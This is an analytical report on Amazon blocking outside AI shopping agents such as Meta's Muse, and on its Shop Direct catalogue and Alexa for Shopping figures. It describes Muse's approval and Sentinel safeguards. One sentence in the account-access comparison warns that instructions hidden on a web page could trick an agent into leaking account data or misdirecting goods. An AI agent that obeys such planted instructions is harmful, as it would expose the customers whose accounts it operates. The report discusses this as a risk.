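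In early December 2026 the case still appeared to be before the district court, with no reported ruling on the contract claims or the accusation. No injunction prevented Perplexity's users from sending the Assistant to Amazon, and no court had made a final decision on whether Perplexity had broken any law by letting them.

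## September 2026: Amazon blocks Meta's Muse, and its rule is compared with its own practice

Amazon's next dispute after Perplexity was with Meta, the much larger company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released a personal AI agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it twelve days later.

People downloaded Muse more than 730,000 times in five days, and by 18 September it was the top free app in Apple's App Store, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said people use it for shopping more than for anything else.

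### How Muse shops

People write to Muse much as they would text a friend, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each user's agent has its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, where it has a web browser and can keep working after the user closes the app. This is an important difference from Perplexity's Comet, which runs on the user's own computer.

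In its launch post, Meta (2026) said Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Muse doesn't ask the user about ordinary browsing. PPC Land reported that Meta's designers limited approval requests to steps that are hard to undo, because people who must approve every step soon approve everything.

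The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code within hours of the launch and found three ways for it to pay. In browser mode, Muse types card details into the store's ordinary checkout form. In the other two modes, it sends the order through an interface, one for stores that use Shopify and one for stores that take payments through Stripe. To find products, Muse can either look them up in Shopify's catalogue, which gives exact data, or read web pages, which is slower and more fragile but works almost anywhere.

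Muse presumably had to use its browser to shop on Amazon, since Amazon had not agreed to connect with it. Suppose a user asks Muse to reorder the coffee filters they bought on Amazon last spring. Muse opens Amazon in its browser, and the user enters their password if Muse doesn't already have it. Muse opens the order history, finds the filters and checks the current price. It then shows the user a card with the choices "Allow" and "Deny", and places the order if the user allows it.

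Amazon receives these requests from a computer in Meta's cloud that is logged in as the customer. That probably makes Muse easier to detect than Comet, whose requests come from the shopper's own IP address. It may also weaken Meta's legal position, because the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August largely on the ground that the customer's computer connected to Amazon. With Muse, Meta's computer makes the connection. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, called the ruling an early and influential guidepost for retailers, but it is a less reliable guide for agents built like Muse.

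### The request, the refusal and the block

Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined. Amazon later told Bloomberg that it began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block that night on GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a pop-up notice that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and added that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. The notice therefore addressed the customer, who has a contract with Amazon, although Amazon's dispute was with Meta.

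Meta's shares closed more than 11% higher the next day, and Deutscher took this as a sign that investors did not expect the block to hurt Muse's popularity.

### Amazon's objections, and what Meta has answered

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's five specific objections, collected from several news outlets. Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment, so its only answers are the ones it gave at the launch.

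Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would be using the store. Meta had announced publicly that Muse could shop across the internet, which isn't the same as telling Amazon. As Constantin pointed out, the two companies are business partners, so Meta could easily have told Amazon directly. But Amazon must have known by the time it asked Meta to remove the store. From then on the companies disagreed about whether Muse should be there at all, and earlier notice would not have settled that.

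Amazon also said Muse does not identify itself while it browses, although Amazon's terms require it to. Meta has not answered this complaint. It is believable, because Kaziukėnas says that in browser mode Muse fills in forms as a person would.

Amazon's third objection was that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both statements can be true, although TechSpot thought they partly contradicted each other. Meta says that it puts passwords, including those a person types into Muse's browser, into secure storage, and that Muse can use them without seeing them. The language model may therefore never receive a password, even though a machine in Meta's cloud stores it.

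Deutscher reported that Meta could, in theory, access the data on users' machines. Meta was testing a version that would encrypt each machine with a key that only the user holds, and planned to release it later in 2026. Until then, customers have to trust Meta with their Amazon passwords. Some will be happy to, but Amazon has a legitimate interest in whether the passwords are safe, because it has to deal with the consequences if somebody steals them and uses them in its store.

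Amazon told Business Insider that Muse was also scraping account data. "Scraping" usually means copying information in bulk, but Amazon's more detailed description sounds milder. It said Muse can view a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks it to. A customer who wants to reorder coffee filters has good reason to ask. But Amazon can't see what happens to the data afterwards, and it told GeekWire that this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

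In its launch post, Meta addressed part of this concern by saying it doesn't share conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. It also said users can opt out of letting it train its AI models on their interactions with Muse, which implies that it may otherwise do so. Meta did not say in the post whether those interactions include what Muse reads in a customer's Amazon account.

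Amazon's last objection was that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages and show people products chosen without regard to their history. This fits poorly with the previous complaint, because if Muse reads a customer's purchase history, it can use that history to choose products. Meta also says that Muse remembers what its user tells it, so it might know about a new baby or a nut allergy before Amazon does. Amazon may be right that its recommendations are better, but customers can judge that for themselves.

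Identification and credentials are the strongest of the five because both concern things that Amazon can't check from outside and that could harm customers if they went wrong.

Advertising was not on this list, although it clearly matters to Amazon. Herrera's sources said Amazon worried about losing advertising revenue, about the quality of Muse's search results, and about a weaker relationship with its customers. Amazon had made a narrower argument about advertising in its case against Perplexity, where it said that traffic from AI agents forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon's security objections may still be sincere, but its commercial concerns suggest that it could remain reluctant even if Meta resolved every one of those objections.

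### Google's and OpenAI's agents, and the talks with Meta

On 25 September TechSpot ran a headline saying that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. In the article, Alfonso Maruccia wrote that Amazon was "actively working" to block them, but cited no statement from Amazon.

The policy was older than the headline suggested, since Amazon had named both companies' bots in its robots.txt file in 2025. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet" and would resist for quite a while.

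However, those lines in robots.txt are only requests, whereas Amazon actively blocked Muse. TechSpot's article is weak evidence that Amazon was about to block Google and OpenAI too. It also appeared a few days before OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, so it contains no useful information about them.

The block on Muse was still in place on 25 November, when Herrera reported that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss ending it. They were negotiating mainly over search results and advertising, but also had to work out how Muse would connect to Amazon. Both chief executives would probably have to approve any deal. Both companies declined to comment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

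Amazon and Meta could plausibly make a deal. For example, Muse could show some of Amazon's paid listings, or Meta could give Amazon a share of the transaction fees it eventually hopes to charge. If Muse connected through an interface, it could also identify itself and might not need the customer's password.

Meta has some bargaining power because Muse's users can shop elsewhere. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) listed Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify among Meta's partners. It also cited figures from Forter, a fraud-prevention company, showing that Muse placed 52% of all orders from AI agents at the stores in Forter's network between 19 and 25 November. This share compares Muse only with other agents. If agents place very few orders in total, Amazon loses little by waiting.

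### The rule, in Amazon's words

Amazon defended the block with a general rule. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said outside applications that shop for people at other companies should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" on whether to take part. Amazon had said almost exactly the same about Perplexity in November 2025. Both times it cited food delivery apps and the restaurants they take orders for. It also mentioned online travel agencies and airlines.

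Buy for Me also fits this description, because it is an application that makes purchases for customers from other businesses. To a merchant such as a small stationery shop, Amazon is the outside company, just as the delivery app is to the restaurant in Amazon's comparison.

"Respect" could mean that an agent may not use a store until the store agrees, or that it may start without asking but must leave if the store objects. Amazon's examples favour the first reading, since an airline normally has an agreement with the agencies that sell its tickets. But Amazon's own conduct in 2025 could have been acceptable only under the second.

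The table applies the rule to both companies, with Amazon's objections to Muse as the tests.

| Test | Muse in Amazon's store | Buy for Me and Shop Direct in other stores |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None, according to Amazon | None for many merchants, who found out from their orders |
| Identification | None while browsing, according to Amazon | A special email address on each order; unclear before checkout |
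| Refusal | Meta declined to remove Amazon | Amazon removes merchants who ask |
| Credentials | Meta's cloud stores the customer's Amazon password | Apparently no password, because the agent seems to check out as a guest |
| Customer relationship | The order goes through the customer's own Amazon account | The merchant gets a name and address, but not the customer's own email address |

**Notice.** Amazon says Meta failed to give notice, but Amazon also listed shops without telling them, and some found out only after customers complained. Amazon's failure did more damage because a shop with one employee may not notice for months, whereas Amazon has engineers who watch for unusual traffic and dealt with Muse in under two weeks. The product feeds that Amazon opened in March 2026 are an improvement for merchants who choose to use them, since those merchants know they are taking part.

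Amazon requires outside agents to identify themselves from their first request. In its complaint against Perplexity, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, it claimed a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers", which a merchant could reasonably claim too. Merchants can recognise Amazon's orders by their email addresses, but only at the checkout. That is still more identification than Amazon says it gets from Muse.

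The merchants' accounts do not show whether Buy for Me also gives its name in the user-agent string. If it does, merchants who know the name can block it and Amazon is following its own rule; otherwise, Amazon is doing what it accused Perplexity of. Shopify's software flagged some of the orders as possible fraud, which shows that the agent did not identify itself in a way the software recognised as legitimate.

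Amazon has clearly handled refusals better than Meta. It removed the products of merchants who contacted the right address, whereas Meta did not grant a similar request from Amazon. But merchants can refuse only if they know about Amazon's programme.

However, some stores had in effect set a condition in advance, because Shopify's notice in its merchants' robots.txt files forbids automated purchases without a final review step. Buy for Me asks the customer to confirm the order on Amazon's page, before the agent visits the store, and shows only an estimated total. Amazon could argue that this is a review. A merchant could answer that it isn't a final one, because the customer never sees the total at the store's own checkout. Muse's approval card comes closer than Buy for Me to meeting Shopify's condition if it appears after Muse has reached the checkout and shows the actual total.

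Muse and Buy for Me differ greatly in the account access they need. A customer who uses Muse on Amazon gives it access to an account that may contain years of orders, several addresses and a saved card. Instructions hidden on a web page could trick the agent into revealing that information or sending goods to the wrong address. Buy for Me appears to check out as a guest, using a name, an address and a means of payment that the customer has already given Amazon. It doesn't open any account that the customer has with the merchant. It can still order the wrong thing, but it has much less information to expose.

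Sammy Gorin used Buy for Me to make a purchase from the password-protected section of her own website, which is hard to reconcile with this picture. Her purchase shows that Amazon's systems had reached something a store had tried to keep private, which is close to what Amazon says it fears from outside agents, though it does not show that Amazon used anyone's password.

Amazon complains that agents come between it and its customers, but Buy for Me does this to merchants more thoroughly. When Muse orders coffee filters from Amazon, Amazon knows who bought them, adds the order to the customer's history, and can email the customer an offer on coffee the next day. When Buy for Me orders a backpack, the shopper never sees the merchant's website, and the merchant's emails have to go through Amazon.

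In return, Amazon may bring merchants customers they would never have reached. But Amazon already has a relationship with most of the people who would send Muse to its store, so it has less to gain from being discovered than the merchants do, and more existing business to lose, mainly in advertising.

### Whether Amazon applies a double standard

People made this accusation well before Muse existed. Futurism, a technology news site, suggested in its report on the Perplexity dispute that jealousy was a likely explanation, since Amazon was introducing Buy for Me at the same time. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* likewise noted that Amazon was blocking outside bots while investing heavily in its own. That alone proves little, because a company can build its own agent and still have good reasons to block a particular outside one.

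The charge is more serious when it rests on Amazon's terms for Buy for Me, which tell customers that Amazon is acting as their agent. Many of the stores where Amazon shopped had not agreed to this, so its authority to place orders there came from the customer. But when a customer gives Meta the same authority, Amazon says the store must agree too. By that rule, Amazon should have asked the merchants first, unless the customer's permission is enough, in which case Muse may shop on Amazon.

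Amazon can avoid this dilemma by arguing that the customer's permission is enough until the store objects. This would distinguish its conduct from Meta's, since Amazon leaves when a merchant objects and Meta stayed after Amazon objected. The principle is coherent and is the best defence of Amazon's conduct, but it works only if stores have a fair chance to object. They have little chance if an agent arrives without notice and they can recognise it only from its orders.

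Amazon's defenders can also point out that an agent inside a customer's account can see and do far more than one that fills in a guest checkout form. That difference holds up well, even allowing for Gorin's case, and would justify stricter rules for Muse than for Buy for Me. It doesn't by itself justify a complete ban, because Amazon could offer limited access, such as an interface that accepts orders without revealing the customer's history. The talks with Meta may produce such an arrangement.

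A third defence is that the merchant still makes the sale, at its own price, and receives the money. This is true, but Amazon also makes the sale when Muse buys from it, so the same defence would justify Muse's uninvited purchases.

The difference in access also can't explain how Amazon treats product data, because reading a price on a public page doesn't require a customer's password. Amazon asks Google's and OpenAI's crawlers not to read such pages in its store, yet it probably built most of Shop Direct's catalogue by reading them in other retailers' stores.

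Amazon, like any merchant, is entitled to ask crawlers to stay away. But Amazon has staff to keep track of new crawlers and has repeatedly added their names to its file, while a small shop may not know that Amazon is collecting its product data.

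## October 2026: the enlarged Shop Direct catalogue

While Amazon was keeping Muse out of its store, it was adding other stores' products to its own search results. On 28 October 2026 The Information reported that Amazon was listing 250 million products from rival sites to battle agents. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026), a German article about a new portal for merchants, reports that Amazon spoke at about the same time of "hundreds of millions" of products from other stores. That is consistent with 250 million, but it would also fit a much larger catalogue.

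Many of these sites belong to shops far too small to compete with Amazon, and some belong to Amazon's own sellers, so "rival" describes them only loosely. It is unclear whether the list includes large competitors such as Walmart.

It is also unclear how Amazon obtained the additional products. Amazon had probably collected most of its March catalogue from public websites. Syndicators' feeds must have supplied some of the growth since then, but a feed from a shop whose listings Amazon had already copied would correct those listings but add few new ones. The new portal probably supplied few of the 250 million, because it had only just opened. The increase is therefore poor evidence that merchants had agreed to take part.

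### What the number measures

Shop Direct had just over 100 million products on 11 March, so it grew to about two and a half times that size in under eight months. It grew by an average of around 650,000 products a day, more than the half million that Buy for Me covered in total in November 2025.

Amazon's own selection is still larger, though no longer by much on some measures. Amazon's *Explore our stores* puts it at hundreds of millions of products, including 300 million with free Prime delivery. Nova, which sells software to Amazon sellers, estimates 350 million listings on the marketplace. If these figures are comparable, Amazon now has about five products from other stores for every six it delivers free to Prime members.

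The catalogue totals may not be comparable, because they depend on what Amazon counts as one product. Amazon could count a T-shirt in five sizes and four colours as one product or twenty, and the same pyjamas sold by thirty shops as one product or thirty. A catalogue could therefore double in size while adding little that shoppers couldn't already find.

A listing may also be for a product nobody can buy. In January Amazon was showing products that Angie Chua's stationery shop had deleted long before. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*, Amazon says it checks price and stock before a Buy for Me listing goes live. That should catch products that have already sold out, but a shop might sell its last one the next day.

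Most of the 250 million products will rarely appear in search results. Someone who searches for "white candle" sees a few dozen results, and Amazon has plenty of its own candles to show. Amazon's Amanda Doerr told Retail Brew that customers appreciated Shop Direct when they were looking for a specific brand. The most important listings are therefore probably from brands that people already search for by name.

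Amazon also said that tens of millions of customers had discovered these hundreds of millions of products since the launch. The statement probably combines the number of people who have seen any Shop Direct listing with the number of products on offer, because it is hard to believe that shoppers have opened the page for almost every product.

Amazon's agent also cannot buy everything in the catalogue. Schock reports that Amazon still offers Buy for Me only for suitable products. In March the feature covered "tens of millions" of products, which could have been anywhere from a fifth of the catalogue to nearly all of it.

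### The merchant workspace

The merchant portal Amazon promised in March came late. Nova had expected it by the end of June, but Schock reported the launch on 4 November, under the name Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. The workspace is free, and for now its listings reach only customers in the United States.

To join, shop owners create an account and confirm that they own their shop's website, which presumably stops strangers from sending Amazon false prices in the shop's name. They can then supply their catalogue through a syndicator or connect directly through the Selling Partner API, the interface that marketplace sellers' software already uses. Amazon now lists VersaFeed as a syndicator, along with the three companies it announced in March. Modern Retail noted in March that Amazon's feed format resembled the one for Google Shopping, so a shop that advertises there should have most of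 the data ready.

Once a merchant's catalogue is connected, the workspace shows which products are active and visible to customers. This is an improvement on January, when merchants had to work that out from strange orders or by searching Amazon for their own goods. But merchants who don't know that Amazon is listing their products have no reason to open an account and look.

The merchant keeps control of stock, prices, shipping, returns and customer service. Amazon decides where a listing appears in its search results and when its assistant recommends the product. Schock mentions no setting that would let a merchant accept the link but refuse Buy for Me, although such a setting would suit shops that complained mainly about the agent's orders.

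A shop that controls its product data is also responsible for mistakes in it. EcomCrew's *Amazon Shop Direct Now Accepts Third-Party Product Feeds* warned that errors in a feed appear directly in Amazon's results. If the candle shop enters $4.50 for a candle that costs $45, Amazon will advertise it at $4.50. A shopper who follows the link will see the correct price on the shop's page and may feel tricked. With Buy for Me, ZonWizard said Amazon allowed a difference of $10 without asking the customer again, and the difference here is $40.50. The shop is therefore unlikely to have to sell the candle for $4.50, but it will probably lose the sale.

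Participation is free, but Schock points out that syndicators may charge for their service. The direct connection avoids that expense but needs software that works with Amazon's interface, and the owner of a small shop may not have anyone to set it up. The workspace is still the best option Amazon has given small shops, because it doesn't require a contract with a syndicator.

Merchants can leave at any time, but leaving may not remove their products, because Amazon built much of the catalogue without feeds. If the candle shop disconnects its feed, Amazon could in principle go back to collecting the same products from the shop's public pages. A merchant who wants its products off Amazon should therefore also use the separate opt-out and then check that the listings have gone.

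### The licence over catalogue data

*Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the programme's terms also grant Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and reproduce a participating merchant's catalogue data and to create derivative works from it. The article is a weak source because it does not reproduce the clause, and theUnhashed, the cryptocurrency news site that published it, labels it as "generated" by its author.

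The report is plausible, however, because Amazon asks for similar rights elsewhere. Amazon's *ASCS Customer Agreement*, a contract for businesses that use its supply-chain services, gives Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to the customer's materials. The licence is non-exclusive, so the customer can still give the same rights to others. It lasts as long as the customer's intellectual property rights, which for a photograph can be many decades.

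Amazon needs some licence of this kind because it has to copy the candle shop's photographs to show them, and cropping a picture or shortening a description may create a derivative work. "Royalty-free" means Amazon pays nothing for this, and few merchants would expect payment for being listed.

The same words could allow much more, such as combining the shop's description with other companies' text to write a new one, or using the photographs to improve Amazon's shopping assistant. How much more depends on whether the terms limit the licence to running Shop Direct. If the licence lasts as long as the one for supply-chain services, merchants who leave can remove their products from Amazon's search results but can't withdraw Amazon's right to use material they have already supplied.

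The licence is mainly valuable for photographs and original descriptions, which US copyright law protects. It matters less for prices and stock levels, because copyright does not protect facts. Amazon needs no licence to repeat that a candle costs $45, but the feed gives it prompt and accurate access to such facts.

This is difficult for shops that sell other companies' brands. A children's clothing shop may have a manufacturer's permission to show its photographs on the shop's own website. The shop may not be able to pass that permission on to Amazon, let alone allow Amazon to alter the pictures. Even if its supply contracts allow the products to appear on Amazon, the shop would need to check what they say about the photographs before sending its catalogue.

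A shop that Amazon listed without asking has not accepted these terms, so Amazon can't rely on them to use that shop's pictures. Amazon therefore has a legal reason to prefer merchants who sign up, besides wanting better data. The rights would be even more useful if Amazon built the database Reuters described in November, which would cover nearly every product on sale.

### How a larger catalogue could hold shoppers

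Suppose a shopper wants walking boots from a small brand that doesn't sell on Amazon. Without Shop Direct, she searches Amazon, finds only other boots and goes elsewhere. One failed search does Amazon little harm, but if this happens often, she may stop trying Amazon first and have an outside agent shop for her across many stores. Once she is used to the agent, she may also ask it for things that Amazon does sell.

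With Shop Direct, the same search finds the boots. Amazon earns no commission when she buys them from the brand, but she has no reason to try the agent that day. The next time she shops, she starts on Amazon again and may well buy something from Amazon itself. Doerr told Retail Brew that Amazon wanted every shopping journey to begin there, even if it ended elsewhere, and said, "We think that earns trust."

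A bigger catalogue makes each search more likely to succeed. It also gives Alexa for Shopping more products to recommend, which weakens one of the main arguments for using an outside agent.

The catalogue is more useful to Amazon because Amazon also blocks outside agents. Amazon's assistant can compare boots in Amazon's store with boots from other shops, but an outside agent that respects the block can compare only those from other shops. If both policies work, together they will gradually give Amazon access to everyone else's products while its competitors have no access to Amazon's.

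### Where the reasoning could fail

The biggest gap in Shop Direct is price comparison. Amazon says the program shows products "not currently sold in Amazon's store", so it can help a shopper find boots that Amazon lacks, but it isn't meant to show her that another store sells the same kettle as Amazon for $10 less. An outside agent can do that. Even 250 million extra products won't help a shopper who uses an agent mainly to find the lowest price.

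Amazon could close this gap by listing other stores' offers for products it already sells. But it would then send away customers who were about to buy from it or from a seller who pays it a fee. A maker of outside agents has no store of its own to protect, but it may favour a particular shop for other reasons, such as a fee on the sale.

Shoppers might also use agents to save effort rather than to get a wider choice. Someone planning a child's birthday with ChatGPT or Muse may ask it to order the candles too, since it already has the date and the number of guests. To use Amazon's catalogue, she would have to open another app and explain the party again, however many products the catalogue lists.

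Amazon's block on outside agents makes this worse. *AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers*, a newsletter, cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that Amazon's share of agent-driven traffic is roughly 0.4%, the lowest among major retailers. Shop Direct can help keep shoppers who start on Amazon, but it can do little to win back those who start with an agent Amazon blocks.

Outside agents can also reach many of the same shops. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that in September Shopify welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it. Muse can look up products in Shopify's catalogue, so a brand with a Shopify store may appear in both Muse and Shop Direct. Amazon then gains a product without taking it away from Muse. The catalogue would be a much stronger defence if merchants had to choose between Amazon and the agents, but nothing in Amazon's announcements suggests that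 they do.

Finally, a larger catalogue helps only if the listings are accurate. A shopper who follows a link to sold-out boots wastes more time than if Amazon had shown nothing. If the new listings are mostly as unreliable as some of those in January, shoppers could learn to ignore the Shop Direct label.

The same steps would work against Google, so the size of the catalogue can't show which competitor Amazon had in mind. Forrester noted that Amazon had overtaken Google as a starting point for shopping, but that Google regained the lead a few years later. Amazon had good reason to list 250 million more products even if it expected outside agents to remain rare.

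### What merchants and fee-paying sellers stand to gain or lose

The plain link is attractive to a merchant who has stayed off Amazon. It can bring customers who would not otherwise have found the shop, and the merchant deals with them directly and pays no commission. Amazon says it can't see whether those visitors buy anything, but the merchant can, so the merchant is better placed to judge whether the programme works.

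Shop Direct may send merchants disappointingly few customers. Amazon reported "millions" of referrals by March, which even on a generous reading is an average of fewer than 23 per merchant. The catalogue has since grown much larger, and if shoppers' interest in other stores' products hasn't grown as fast, each listing will get fewer visits.

The danger of relying on Amazon, which the consultant Jessica Totillo Coster raised in March, applies mainly to merchants who sell a lot through it. A shop that gets two sales a month from Amazon can leave easily, but one that gets a third of its sales there would have to accept a new fee or a lower position in the results. Amazon already sells placement in its search results, so it has an obvious way to charge these merchants later.

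A cautious merchant could limit the risk by sending only part of its catalogue, provided Amazon doesn't add the rest itself. The candle shop might include its best-known products, which people search for by name, and leave out anything it makes in small batches. It could then compare the resulting sales with the cost of the feed.

Sellers who already pay Amazon have more reason to complain. Nova warned them of more competition from merchants who don't pay the standard referral fee, Amazon's commission on a marketplace sale, or have to manage stock in Amazon's warehouses. If the fee on a $40 candle is 15%, the seller pays Amazon $6. A Shop Direct merchant could charge $34 for a similar candle and have the same amount left before other costs.

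In return for the fee, the seller's customers pay through Amazon's checkout, have the A-to-z Guarantee, and may get free Prime delivery. A shopper might well pay $6 more for these benefits rather than buy from an unfamiliar website. Shop Direct lists only products that Amazon lacks, which also protects the seller from competing over the identical candle. Sellers of generic goods are less protected, because a shopper may not care which company's plain white candle arrives.

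Some sellers could use the programme to avoid Amazon's fees. Nova describes an "ultra-hybrid" approach in which a brand supplies some products to Amazon wholesale, sells others in the marketplace and lists the rest through Shop Direct. A candle seller might keep its popular candles in the marketplace, where fast delivery wins sales, and move slow-selling ones to its own website, where Amazon would still show them to shoppers. Amazon would lose little if sellers moved only products that hardly sell. If they moved popular products too, Amazon would lose more in fees and have a strong reason to start charging for Shop Direct.

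## 29 October 2026: what Amazon's figures show about shoppers and agents

Amazon published its results for July to September 2026 the day after The Information reported the larger Shop Direct catalogue. Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts how many people were using Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's own assistant, and played down the threat from outside agents. Analysts had reason to ask about that threat because Amazon's advertising had grown more slowly than they expected.

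### Alexa for Shopping

Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* reports that the assistant replaced Rufus in May 2026 and that customers can use it without a Prime membership or an Echo device. They can ask it questions in the main search bar without opening a separate chatbot.

Amazon wanted a shopping conversation to continue from one device to the next. For example, a shopper researching laptops in the Amazon app can set a price alert. When the price drops, an Echo in the kitchen announces it, and the shopper can tell Alexa to buy the laptop. The assistant also writes buying guides, compares products side by side and shows a year of price history.

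Some features of Amazon's own agent need little supervision. Scheduled Actions can put items in the basket for the customer to review, while Auto-Buy places an order by itself once a product falls to a price the customer has chosen. A customer who uses Auto-Buy may not look at search results on the day of the purchase, and so may not see the advertisements there. The agent can therefore reduce Amazon's advertising revenue too, but Amazon decides what the agent shows people and could sell advertising space in it.

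On the day of the results, Amazon added more than 100 tasks to Alexa, most of them things customers do after a purchase. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) lists examples such as skipping a regular delivery, asking about an unfamiliar charge and finding out where a refund is. An outside agent would have to enter the customer's account to do any of these, and Amazon had objected to Muse doing that.

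On 6 November, Amazon began letting some US customers text the assistant. They can, for example, send it a photo of a recipe, and it will add the ingredients to their basket. James (2026), in *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*, reported that the assistant also shows Shop Direct products by text and that Amazon planned to offer the service to millions more customers within weeks. Texting makes Amazon's assistant a little more like Muse, since customers no longer have to open Amazon's app to start shopping. Amazon also brought its AI shopping features to Canada that month, as MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) reported on 12 November.

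### What the usage figures measure

Jassy said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, that their interactions with it had grown 570%, and that US customers who used it spent 50% more per order than those who didn't (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

The 400 million figure measures reach, so somebody who asked one question in January and never came back presumably counts as much as a daily user. The total must also include people who used Rufus, because Alexa for Shopping was less than six months old. In October 2025 Amazon had reported 250 million Rufus users for the year so far, and Axios gives more than 300 million for the whole of 2025. The new total is about a third higher than that full-year figure.

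Growth of 570% means customers had 6.7 times as many interactions as a year earlier. If the number of users grew by only a third, each user had about five times as many interactions on average. People may have found the assistant much more useful, but Amazon had also put it in the search bar and on Echo devices, where customers would come across it more often. Jassy's figure does not separate the two effects. The figure also depends on what Amazon counts as an interaction, since a customer who asks for a tent, then a smaller tent, then a green one could have had one interaction or three.

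Amazon also said that use of the assistant's agentic features had grown more than eightfold since the start of the year (Schock 2026, *Alexa for Shopping*). Those features carry out tasks for customers as well as answering questions, so this figure is more relevant to the dispute with outside agents. Without the starting number, though, the increase could be from one million uses to eight million or from 100 million to 800 million.

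People who choose to use the assistant may already have been bigger spenders, so the 50% figure does not show that the assistant makes people spend 50% more.

In an invented example, a store has 100 customers who each place one order. Half always spend $80 and half always spend $40. The store introduces an assistant that doesn't change what anybody buys but appeals more to the big spenders, perhaps because they shop more often and like to try new features.

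| | Use the assistant | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who spend $80 | 40 | 10 |
| Customers who spend $40 | 10 | 40 |
| Average order | $72 | $48 |

The users' average order is 50% larger, although the store's total sales are $6,000 with or without the assistant.

The type of purchase could have the same effect. Someone about to buy a laptop has more reason to ask for advice than someone buying soap, so the assistant may attract people who are already planning a large order. The figure is also per order, so a customer who combines two $40 orders into one $80 order doubles their average without spending more.

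Jassy's figure compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't, so it doesn't isolate the assistant's effect. Amazon's 2025 claim that Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase has the same weakness, because someone who asks whether a kettle fits under a shelf is probably already close to buying it. Amazon could measure the effect by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend.

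Amazon's one claim about cause and effect is its estimate, reported by Fortune (2025), that Rufus would bring in over $10 billion a year in sales that Amazon would not otherwise have made. Spread over 250 million users, that is about $40 each per year. In the invented example, a shopper whose orders really rose from $48 to $72 would spend more than that extra amount in two orders. The comparison is rough because Amazon has improved the assistant since then and many of the 250 million hardly used it. Still, it suggests that the assistant's effect on an ordinary user is much smaller than 50%.

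### How many people shop through outside agents

Jassy told analysts that few customers did much shopping through outside agents. He said the experience was "still not great" and no more convenient than going directly to a retailer, where a customer could research a product or order it with one click.

Jassy was probably right about simple purchases. Someone who wants the same coffee filters as last time can reorder them on Amazon in seconds, whereas with an agent they have to write a message, wait, and approve the order. An agent is more useful to someone who needs eight things from four stores or doesn't yet know what to buy. His comparison also assumes the customer has already picked a retailer, and an outside agent can help with that choice.

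Amazon is partly responsible for the poor experience, because it was blocking Muse. The small number of people who shop on Amazon through outside agents is therefore weak evidence of how many would like to.

Jassy said, as he had a year earlier, that he expected Amazon to work with outside agents. According to Constantin, though, Jassy believed Alexa for Shopping would remain the main agent for buying from Amazon because it already had the customer's purchase history, address and payment details. That is a real advantage, but Amazon can also do much to make his prediction come true, because it decides which other agents may access its store.

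Zuckerberg had been more optimistic about Meta's Muse a week before Jassy's remarks. He said that shopping was its most common use, that more than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was above $200. Both men could be right, because shopping can be Muse's most common use even if purchases made through it are a tiny part of retail.

Over 10 million people had set up Muse, so at least 2.5 million had shopped with it in its first six weeks or so. If each had made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million. Amazon (2026) reported North American sales of $112.9 billion for the quarter, or about $52 billion every six weeks, so Muse's sales would have been about 1% of Amazon's in the region.

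This estimate could be far off in either direction. Meta's "shopping" might include asking for gift ideas without buying anything, and some users might have bought many things. If the estimate is roughly right, Muse had grown very fast for a new app but was still much too small to hurt Amazon.

Both chief executives were describing their own products, and figures from outside the two companies cover only parts of the question. Herrera cites a November 2026 survey by the National Retail Federation, a trade association, in which about half of holiday shoppers said they planned to use AI in some way to help them buy. That would include asking ChatGPT what to give a ten-year-old and then buying the present in a shop. The survey also asked about plans, not purchases. It is better evidence that people want help from AI than that they want an agent to buy for them.

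Forter's figures cover actual purchases at stores in its network, but they compare Muse only with other agents, so they can't be used to test Jassy's claim.

Retailers' disappointing sales through ChatGPT support Jassy, but they predate Muse, which is a more capable product and reached millions of people within weeks.

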